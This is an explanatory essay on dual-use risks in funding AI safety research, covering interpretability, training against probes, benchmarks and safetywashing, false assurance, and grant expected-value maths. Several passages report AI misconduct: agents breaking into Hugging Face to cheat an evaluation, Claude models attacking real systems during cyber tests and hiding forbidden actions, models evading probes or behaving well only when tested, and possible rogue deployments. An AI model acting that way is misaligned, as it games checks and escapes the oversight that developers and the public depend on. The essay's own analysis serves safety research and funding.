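In August 2025, the Stanford researcher Potts proudly listed interpretability's contributions to model performance in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replying to people who said that the field never improves anything. His examples go back to 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of explaining an image network's decisions to find a state-of-the-art classifier. Studies of induction heads led to the state space models H3 and, later, BASED, and the discovery of register tokens improved Transformers that process images.

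The most far-reaching example is the work on positional encodings, which Transformers use to keep track of word order. Researchers studied how early versions failed and devised better ones, which helped make it possible for current models to process very long texts. If that work counts as interpretability, the field has already influenced the leading models. Potts counts it only under a broad definition that covers almost any careful analysis of a network, and had a reason to count generously. A funder considering a grant to trace individual circuits should give this example less weight.

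Potts could not name a success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used interpretability to find the cause or the fix. In mid-2025 the field had therefore demonstrated more benefit to capabilities than to safety, which counts against the claim that it has no externality.

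Interpretability's safety record has since improved. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team now helps investigate incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is gaming its training or tests instead of doing the task. An example of such gaming is the July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation.

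### Goodfire and training with interpretability tools

Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with two of the company's leaders. At the same time, it announced a plan to use its tools while models are still being trained. A charity can fund a detector that never earns money, but Goodfire's investors need it to find customers, and companies that train models are obvious ones.

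Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* illustrates the plan with a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Training computes a small adjustment to the model for each example. Goodfire breaks this adjustment into parts that people can label, such as "arithmetic" and "pirate speech", and aims to let the developer keep one and discard the other. Deleting the pirate part fails because the model learns pirate speech another way, but Goodfire says other algorithms work.

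According to the essay, the same method could let developers stop a model from picking up bad tendencies and let models learn more from fewer examples. The second benefit is a capability gain of the kind Hobbhahn and Chan called direct insight. The large gains are still a forecast, because Goodfire's current techniques shape only fairly simple behaviour.

Its most concrete result, published that month as *Features as Rewards*, concerns hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence. Goodfire trained a probe to detect them and rewarded a model for answers in which the probe found none. Because this could easily teach the model to fool the probe, Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which training could not alter. The method reduced hallucinations over billions of tokens (word fragments), and the probe could still detect them in the trained model. More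 truthful models are safer in some ways and also easier to sell.

Critics worry most about the loss of an independent check. The forum post *goodfire and training on interpretability* argues that training a model to satisfy a detector eventually makes the detector unreliable. If developers train a model until no probe finds deception, the model may have stopped deceiving people or may have learned to deceive them in ways the probe cannot detect. In the second case, a developer who trusts the probe would release a dangerous model with more confidence than before. The post leaves open whether Goodfire's method of choosing among parts of an adjustment avoids the problem.

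Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. This works only if a model that learns to evade the first set does not also evade the second. Some safety researchers defend experiments on this question because nobody yet knows which techniques fail. They worry more about a probe that engineers retrain every hundred steps than about a fixed one, because repeated retraining pushes the model towards states that no probe can read. The hallucination result is encouraging for fixed probes, but a model has more to gain from hiding deception than from hiding an honest mistake.

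Interpretability is also now used to debug models. In September 2026 Ai2, a research institute that publishes the full recipe for its models, described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested fixes that kept the model's other gains. The same technique should help engineers find what limits a model's performance. Goodfire has moved further in that direction with a machine-learning research agent that costs $1,000 a month, the subject of The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

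### The findings about individual neurons

In the autumn of 2026, several groups reported that networks may be much easier to interpret than most researchers had believed. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several concepts into each neuron. To separate the concepts, researchers trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, and studied that instead of the original.

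In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that interpretability researchers misread their own evidence. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and cars, but *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that, on a second look, it was detecting a V shape that both share. Cammarata also examined the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In preliminary audits, about 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable at best.

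One of Cammarata's results bears directly on dual use. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the old image model were easy to interpret. Cammarata then added architectural improvements that engineers had since devised to help networks learn, without changing the model's size or training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Performance and interpretability improved together, contrary to the trade-off Casper had observed in 2023. However, this result shows that capabilities work can improve interpretability, not that making a network more interpretable will make it more capable.

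*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron can still do different jobs at different times. For example, one neuron contributes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

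A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, applies neurons to safety problems. Neurons identified harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than purpose-trained classifiers. They also helped an auditor find behaviour deliberately hidden in a model, and helped to show that most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge only hide it. These results benefit safety, but neurons also steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and a company can steer a model towards whatever behaviour it wants.

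The sceptics have substantial objections. In the same news report, Potts calls Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Someone who understood every neuron in a large model could still be unable to follow what thousands of them do together.

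If even part of the new work holds up, it is getting harder to argue that the tools are too weak to matter, and the few visible effects of earlier work are a poorer guide to new grants. Developers seem to see the value. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. OpenAI could want it for safety, capabilities or both.

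The findings also show that a single grant may change little. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already reported in January 2026, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a model's computation as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. Several groups reached similar conclusions within a year, so a funder who had turned one of them down would have delayed the idea by months at most.

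### Questions for a grant reviewer

A reviewer can start by asking what the project will produce. Hobbhahn and Chan thought detection methods such as probes carried less risk than fundamental insights into how networks learn, and they saw very little risk in work that adds another example of a known kind of finding. The table extends their judgement to 2026 work, ordered roughly from lower to higher risk.

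| Proposed work | How it could advance capabilities | What should worry a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing one more circuit in an existing model | Gives engineers an idea for a design | The circuit explains a general ability, as induction heads did |
| Building a probe for deception | Serves as a reward in training | A developer trains against the only detector it has |
| Tracing bad behaviour to training data | Speeds up debugging | The tool finds useless data as easily as harmful data |
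| Controlling what a model learns from each example | Makes training more efficient | The main measure of success is learning from less data |
| Explaining why one architecture learns better than another | Leads directly to better designs | The result is hard to discover and easy to copy |

A reviewer cannot tell from the type of project alone whether it will reduce or raise risk. Goodfire, for example, turned a hallucination detector into a training reward. The reviewer should also ask who will use the result for safety, and how soon. A probe that a company's monitoring staff have agreed to try has a clearer benefit than a general theory that might one day help them. For the theory, it is useful to ask the applicants Nanda's question of whether someone who cared only about capabilities would want the result.

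Measurement can provide part of the answer. The researcher who saw almost no externality proposed recording a model's general performance alongside the safety measure. If a technique makes deception easier to detect and leaves general performance unchanged, direct insight is probably not a concern. But the comparison cannot show whether the finding will inspire a new design at another company.

If the project uses its tools in training, the applicants should be able to name a separate detector that they will keep out of training, and explain why a model that fools the training tools would not also fool that detector. They should also say whether the probe used in training stays fixed.

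The answers could differ between the two parts of the three-person team's budget. Suppose the first $400,000 pays for a deception probe on openly available models. The risk looks low, and the reviewer would mainly want to know who will test the probe. If the team uses the remaining $200,000 to test whether the probe still works on a much larger model, it will be paying for the evidence a safety user most needs. If the team also plans to explain why the larger model learns faster, the reviewer should assess that work as research on architectures, whatever the proposal is called.

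## Evaluations and benchmarks as dual-use grants

If the three-person team's deception probe works, a company could add it to the checks a model must pass before release. In most such checks, testers give the model tasks and score what it does, without looking inside it. An evaluation is any test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare models.

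An evaluation reduces risk when somebody acts on the result. A company may delay a release or add a safeguard, and a legislator may find a reason to regulate. If the company would have released the same model anyway and nobody else responds, even a perfectly accurate evaluation does not reduce risk.

A test can do harm without changing any such decision. Developers compete on public scores, so a new benchmark gives them a new target. They can train on its tasks or on thousands of similar ones, which are useful because training by trial and error needs tasks that a computer can score. High scores also show investors and criminals what is possible, and a score that suggests a model is safe may be wrong.

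The balance between benefit and risk depends on what the test measures. Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, have the most direct use in safety, since a high score is a reason to restrict the model. General benchmarks, such as those for programming, help forecasters follow the pace of AI, but companies rarely hold back a model because it scores well on them, and they all want higher scores. Tests of behaviour measure tendencies such as deceiving or flattering users. With these tests, false assurance is a bigger worry than acceleration, because a model trained to score well may learn to behave well only when it recognizes a test. Training a model against a probe carries the same danger.

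### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents, models that use software tools and act on their own, and classed the resulting grants as work on the risks of advanced AI. Four of these grants total about $6.6 million. In 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $863,143 for Arvind Narayanan's project at Princeton University to test how well AI can do AI research, and $1,721,079 over two years for Yizheng Chen's benchmark of cybersecurity skills at the University of Maryland. The other two grants were $2,937,000 for Percy Liang's cybersecurity benchmark at Stanford and $1,045,620 for Karthik Narasimhan's software engineering benchmark at Princeton.

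The software engineering grant is the hardest of the four to defend as safety work, because AI companies already compete to sell programming ability. The AI research benchmark is harder to judge. An AI that can do AI research is dangerous because it could speed up progress in every other capability, and companies want one for the same reason. Outsiders could use a good public test to see that this was starting to happen, but every developer could also use it to measure, and so improve, their AI's research ability.

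The Maryland project shows how a grant for a test can pay for capabilities directly. According to *Evaluating the Use of LLM Agents to Provide Better Software Security* (2024), from the university's computing institute, UMIACS, Chen planned to collect very difficult software vulnerabilities that were absent from models' training data, so that models could not reproduce memorized answers. Fixes found by people would be the reference solutions. But Chen also planned to build agents that would find a vulnerability, analyse it and write a patch. Attackers need the first two steps too, so the work helps defenders more than attackers only if defenders patch their systems first.

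Open Philanthropy's public descriptions of the grants give the recipient, amount and purpose, and the university's account says security experts would benefit. Neither names a company or regulator that had agreed to act on the scores. Without such an agreement, a funder can later count the models tested but will struggle to tell whether the test changed a decision. The harm is just as hard to trace, because a company that trains on imitations of a public benchmark doesn't have to tell anyone.

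### A test that changed a model

The Chinese company Moonshot acted on a concern about hacking and used a test to measure the result. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. Because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

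On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, a version of the new model trained with the material solved 90.5%, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81%. Removing the material therefore cut the improvement over Kimi K3 by about a sixth. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7%, so attackers could already get a free model more skilled than the one Moonshot released.

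The test was useful here mainly because it measured how well the safeguard worked. Anyone who heard only that Moonshot had removed the hacking material might have assumed that the model could no longer hack. But publishing the figures also helps attackers decide which free model to use.

Moonshot built the test itself, so the case is weak evidence that a charity needs to fund such work. A charity could still fund a test that outsiders run the same way on every company's models. It could also pay for publication, because companies have little reason to advertise a safeguard that only partly works. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) called Moonshot's frankness unusual for a model launch.

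### The Safetywashing study

Moonshot's test measured the skill that the company wanted to limit. Many benchmarks that researchers present as safety tests are less closely related to safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

To measure capability with a single number, the researchers first collected 26 chat models' scores on a dozen ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. They called each model's result on this combination its capabilities score. The combination accounted for about 71% of the variation.

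They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and used Spearman correlation to compare each safety ranking with the ranking by score. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, zero means no relation, and −100% means reversed rankings. For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. The table shows some of their results, all scored so that higher means safer.

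| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, for experiments on supervising AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Coping with deliberately tricky questions | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
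| Hard science questions, for experiments on supervising AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting prompts written to bypass safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Behaving ethically in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
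| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biology | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks in the study tracked capability closely. They correlated similarly with the computing power used in training, so a company could raise its score on TruthfulQA just by training a larger model. More capable models did better on tests of ethical knowledge, but they also flattered users more. Testing a model's knowledge of ethics is therefore a poor substitute for testing its behaviour.

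How a benchmark is scored can matter as much as what it tests. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The researchers found that a direct measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy, while the Brier score, another common measure, had a correlation of 95.5% on the same questions. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, and that term shrinks as a model gets more answers right, so a model that knows more can get a better score without being better calibrated.

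Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell by argument alone which benchmarks measure something separate from capability. They want the creators of new safety benchmarks to report how strongly scores correlate with capability, and they want safety researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models will not solve by themselves. They also warn that grant applicants have a reason to describe capability work as safety work. A funder could pay for a small pilot on a few dozen existing models before committing to the full benchmark.

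### How far to trust the correlations

A property can still be important when the correlation is high. A truthful model is safer than an untruthful one, whatever the cause. But the correlation suggests that truthfulness will improve without a charity's help, so a grant would have little counterfactual effect. That depends on the trend continuing and on the improvement arriving before anyone relies on the model for something dangerous.

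Comparing many models may also be the wrong way to judge some benchmarks. GPQA was designed to have questions hard enough for experiments in which people supervise a model that knows more than they do. Such an experiment can use a single model, so differences in capability between models do not affect the result. Ren and colleagues reply that people soon ignore rules about how a benchmark should be used. For example, Google DeepMind reported results on one part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure, though the benchmark's creators had included that part only for contrast.

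A low or negative correlation proves less than it may seem to. Purely random scores would have a correlation near zero. The −87.5% for biological weapons knowledge means that the test, with its scores reversed, ranks models by capability about as well as QuALITY does. Ren and colleagues rightly say that nobody can safetywash with it, because bigger models do worse, but someone who wanted a more dangerous model could still use it as a target.

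Later work mostly supports the original finding. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Some of the safety benchmarks, including those for ethics and bias, again had more in common with capability benchmarks than with one another. BBQ-accuracy, often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, agreed better with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get it wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

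Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same stated purpose often ranked models differently. The use of an AI judge to score answers was a better predictor of agreement between benchmarks than a shared subject was. These patterns held for models from before and after October 2024. Benchmarks can disagree without being badly designed, because a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things.

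*Safety, or Just Capability?* shows how small samples can mislead. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared safety benchmarks for AI agents and at first saw a strong trade-off between two of them, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A reviewer who asks applicants for a correlation should therefore also ask how many models they used and how many companies made them.

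The same audit found scores that were easy to misread. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions, a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some degree. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, looked safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it was the worst of those 18 at recognizing harmless behaviour on R-Judge. A weak model can do well on AgentHarm because it fails at the harmful tasks it attempts.

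*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, describes early evidence that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more without being attacked. In several of the studies it covers, agents recognized that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. If the evidence holds up, tests of these problems are better candidates for safety funding than tests of truthfulness, because larger models will not solve these problems.

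### False assurance

A test can be worth having even if it misses some dangerous models, as long as people do not rely on it too much. As an illustration, suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, meaning that they would cause a disaster if released without precautions. A developer without a test takes precautions that prevent half of these disasters, so the risk per model is 5%. The developer then gets a test that catches 40% of dangerous models, withholds the models it catches, and drops its precautions for those that pass. Dangerous models that pass make up 6% of all new models, so the risk rises to 6%. If the test caught 60% of dangerous models, the risk would fall to 4%. If the developer kept its precautions, the test that catches 40% would cut the risk to 3%.

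Dropping precautions after a good test result is a form of risk compensation. In that case, the test reduces risk only if the share of dangerous models it catches is larger than the share of disasters the dropped precautions would have prevented. A funder therefore needs to know which precautions the developer will drop when a model passes.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how difficult it is to judge such evidence from outside. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, as low. The rating in February was "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report bases the current rating on a chain of claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It lists among its limitations the possibility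 that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples in the internal version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

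METR did not find that the report had led anyone to take a dangerous step, so this is evidence of weak assurance, not of harm. But someone who read only the public version would have been more confident in the monitoring than METR was after reading the internal one. If the risk is low mainly because the model's capabilities are limited, the rating could also become outdated with the next model. The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

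METR reached a similarly mixed verdict on another part of the same report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was low but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. METR had concluded in its review of the February edition, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

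Some failures fall outside any test of a model. The Next Web found in the August report that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million contractor chats over eleven months. A test of the filters could have correctly shown that they worked well when switched on, without revealing that they were off for these chats.

### Accidents during testing

To find out the most a model can do, testers usually switch off its safeguards, so a dangerous-capability test often involves the most dangerous version of the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the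 model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

In four other incidents, an outside company's cybersecurity tests connected Claude models to the open internet by mistake. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents because it left out some tests with internet access. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity.

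Testing can cause these accidents, and a funder cannot judge that risk from a benchmark's correlation with capability. The accidents are easier to prevent than most harms in this field. The UK institute no longer leaves internet access on by default, and a funder can check that a proposal budgets for isolating the test systems and having someone read the transcripts.

### The evaluators' case

Evaluators argue that without their work, the public would have to rely on what AI companies choose to disclose. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the companies' own agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human knowing. Outsiders could not have established this from public benchmarks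 because they had no access to the models or to information about how the companies used them.

This kind of work also gives developers less to train on. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes investigating a developer's internal incidents, assessing whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught, and measuring how much AI is speeding up its research. The result is a judgement about one company at one time, so it produces no leaderboard and a rival cannot easily train on it. The drawback is cost, because the investigators must start again when the models change.

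METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, more than ten times the total of Open Philanthropy's four benchmark grants. It is funded by donations but also depends on AI companies for access to their models and for the computing credits to run them. It discloses the conflicts of interest that it cannot remove.

Publishing the findings can itself help developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. If so, full publication would have had the same kind of capabilities externality that worries funders of interpretability research. The redactions reduced that danger but left readers unable to check most of METR's reasoning. METR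 published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

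## Estimating the expected value of a grant that may do harm

To calculate a grant's expected value, a funder lists its possible outcomes, gives each a probability (p) and a value (v), and counts harm as negative:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Open Philanthropy gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of having no effect. The table adds a chance of harm to this example, first using the foundation's figures and then using an illustrative rare disaster.

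| Possible outcomes of the $1 million grant | Expected value | Cost per unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of +100 | 40 | $25,000 |
| 40% chance of +100, 20% chance of −100 | 40 − 20 = 20 | $50,000 |
| 40% chance of +100, 1% chance of −4,000 | 40 − 40 = 0 | no net benefit |

A reviewer could easily round the 1% chance of disaster down to zero, although it adds twice as much expected harm as the 20% chance of moderate harm. Small errors in estimating the chance of disaster also matter, because the grant's expected value is 20 units if that chance is really 0.5% and -40 units if it is 2%.

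Even specialists disagree widely about probabilities this small. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* compares estimates of the danger from genetically engineered pandemics by superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events, and by experts in the field. For a period of heightened risk, the superforecasters put the annual probability of a pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity at 0.08%, and the experts put it at 0.58%, about seven times as high. For a pandemic that kills everyone, the estimates are 0.0002% and 0.0228%, a difference of more than 100 times. The two groups disagree most about the worst outcome, which can determine whether a grant's expected value is positive or negative.

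### Whether the worst projects are as extreme as the best

Many effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money, believe that the best charities do orders of magnitude more good than average ones. This is the main argument for hits-based giving. *Counterproductive Altruism* (Kokotajlo and Oprea, 2020) argues that the reasons for believing this are also reasons to expect a few projects to do orders of magnitude more harm than an ordinary failure. In statistical terms, if the distribution of projects' impact has a heavy right tail, it probably has a heavy left tail too.

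The usual evidence that a few projects do exceptional good is famous successes, studies that compare many projects, and weak competition among charities, which can leave an outstanding opportunity unfunded for years. Similar evidence suggests that a few projects do exceptional harm, since history also has famous disasters and weak competition can leave a terrible project running.

Kokotajlo and Oprea also argued that a project's effect is often the product of many independent factors, and that such products vary enormously. But because positive numbers always have a positive product, a left tail requires at least one factor that can be negative. For the three-person team's deception probe, the factors might be how many developers adopt it, how often they rely on it, and how much each use reduces the risk. If the probe gives false assurance, the last factor is negative, and wide adoption multiplies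 the harm.

Another argument is that funding a weak team to pursue an important goal may crowd out a stronger team, in which case the loss is as large as the success would have been. This could make the left tail of the distribution of outcomes about as long as the right tail, but not longer.

Kokotajlo and Oprea give foreign aid, food aid and billionaire philanthropy as examples of classes of giving that could be harmful overall. A class can do harm overall even if almost every project in it does good. If 99 grants each do 10 units of good and one does 1,000 units of harm (illustrative figures), the programme does 10 units of net harm. Kokotajlo and Oprea therefore reject an earlier suggestion by the philosopher William MacAskill that a funder can approximate the value of a class by the value of its best member. A good track record is also weak evidence that a programme is safe. If each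 grant has a 1% chance of disaster, a funder that has made 50 of them has about a 60% chance of never having seen one.

Preventing a very harmful project can also be one of the best things a funder does. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, a LessWrong post by an adviser to donors, urges new grantmakers to look for outstanding projects instead of agonising over borderline ones, but recommends more care when a grant could do serious harm. Moving $1 million from an ordinary project to one ten times as good gains $9 million of value, while moving it from a project half as good as an ordinary one to an ordinary one gains only $500,000. But if a $1 million grant would do ten times as much harm as an ordinary one does good, moving the money to an ordinary project gains $11 million.

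One reader of the argument about left tails offered the leading AI companies as an example, since several grew out of concern about AI safety. Another replied that their staff might otherwise have worked at Google or Meta, with less attention to safety. In a separate discussion, a participant could think of few technologies that existed only because of a particular small group. Political examples seemed easier to find. Without the Black Hand, the secret society linked to the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the First World War might not have happened, or might have taken a different form.

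If that is right, research grants should have a shorter left tail than political ones, because someone else would soon have made the same discovery. But this also shortens the right tail, so it doesn't make the average research grant any more likely to be good. Kokotajlo and Oprea give funders a strong reason not to assume that the worst a grant can do is waste money, but they don't establish how often disasters happen, which funders need to know to use the formula.

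### The optimizer's curse

Even if reviewers are right on average, a funder will tend to overrate the grants it makes. It picks the proposals with the highest scores, and some of those scores are high because the reviewer overestimated the proposal. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero. If the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that option can expect to be disappointed by that much. With ten worthless options the highest estimate would average 1.54, and with a hundred, 2.51. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are far apart, and this still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the simulation figures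 in their paper.

The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for projects of its kind:

adjusted value = m + w × (estimate − m), where w = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here m is the average true value of such projects, s is the standard deviation of their true values, and e is the standard deviation of the reviewer's errors. If s is 1 and e is 2, then w is 1/5, so the reviewer's score gets a fifth of the weight and the average gets the rest. The table applies the formula to a project that a reviewer scored at +3. All figures are illustrative and assume that true values and errors follow bell curves.

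| Average for such projects (m) | Reviewer's error (e) | Adjusted value | Chance that the project is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | +0.6 | 25% |
| −1 | 2 | −0.2 | 59% |
| 0 | 1 | +1.5 | 2% |
| −1 | 1 | +1.0 | 8% |

For a charity that hands out mosquito nets, the average is positive, so the adjustment only makes a very good project look less impressive. When the average could be negative, the adjustment can turn a project that looks good into one the funder should refuse. With an error of 2, this happens to a score of +3 when the average is below −0.75.

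Extreme harm is also very rare under a bell curve. If the average is 0, only about one project in 30,000 is as bad as −4. If Kokotajlo and Oprea are right about the left tail, such projects are more common, and a 25% chance of harm could be much worse than it looks.

The reviewer's error may well be larger than 2. The adviser who wrote for new grantmakers relies heavily on rough numerical estimates and finds they work well for a small, practised team. But the adviser considers most people's estimates "terrible, much worse than mere intuition". If the error is 4, a score of +3 shrinks to about +0.2, even if the average is zero.

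### What average to start from

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company overestimates the effect of a website change when it uses the same experiment to select the change and to measure it. Statisticians can correct the estimate with averages from the company's earlier experiments, but a safety funder has no such record of measured results.

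Statisticians can also estimate the average from the current batch of options, using hierarchical Bayesian analysis. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did a similar paper a year later. But the average of a batch of grant scores reflects only what reviewers believe. If they have all overlooked the same capabilities externality, every score is too high, and no one can detect the error from the scores alone.

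The funder must therefore argue for a starting average, and the available opinions are not very encouraging. One participant in a forum discussion reported that every investigation of an AI project ended with the conclusion that it was nearly as likely to do harm as good, which suggests an average not far above zero. The Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker who doubted that any action could have more than a 60% or 70% chance of doing good may have been assuming a lower average. With a spread of 1 and an error of 2, a project scored at +3 has a 65% chance of doing good only if the average is about −0.3. Both opinions are guesses, and neither is specifically about research grants.

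A single average for all safety grants is also too crude. A reviewer might start slightly above zero for a probe that detects deception and below zero for a study of why one architecture learns better than another. It would help if reviewers stated the average at which their recommendation would change. Colleagues who can't agree on whether the true average is −0.2 or +0.3 may well agree that it is above −0.75.

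Other funders' decisions also provide some evidence. The adviser to donors points out that if a project could have found money elsewhere and nobody funded it, other funders may have known of a reason not to. The adviser suggests asking them, though they cannot always share their reasons. This is a particular problem with dual-use research, where explaining why a finding would help developers may itself help them.

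### Paying to find out first

When a score deserves so little weight, the funder may do better to spend money on a more accurate one. The most that such research can be worth is the difference between deciding with full knowledge and deciding now:

value of perfect information = expected value of deciding after learning the outcome − expected value of deciding now

Open Philanthropy's second grant is worth 20 units if the foundation must decide now. If it could first learn whether the grant would do harm, it would refuse in those cases and keep the full 40 units of expected benefit. The information is therefore worth 20 units, as much as the grant, even without counting the money saved by refusing. For the grant with a 1% chance of disaster, the information is worth 40 units and the grant is worth nothing. In general, if a grant has a positive expected value, learning whether it would do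 harm is worth more than the grant whenever the expected harm exceeds half the expected benefit.

Real research is imperfect. Suppose, for illustration, that a study would flag 80% of harmful grants and wrongly flag 10% of the others. If the foundation refused every grant the study flagged, its expected benefit would fall from 40 units to 36 and its expected harm from 20 to 4. The net value would rise from 20 to 32, so the study would be worth up to 12 units.

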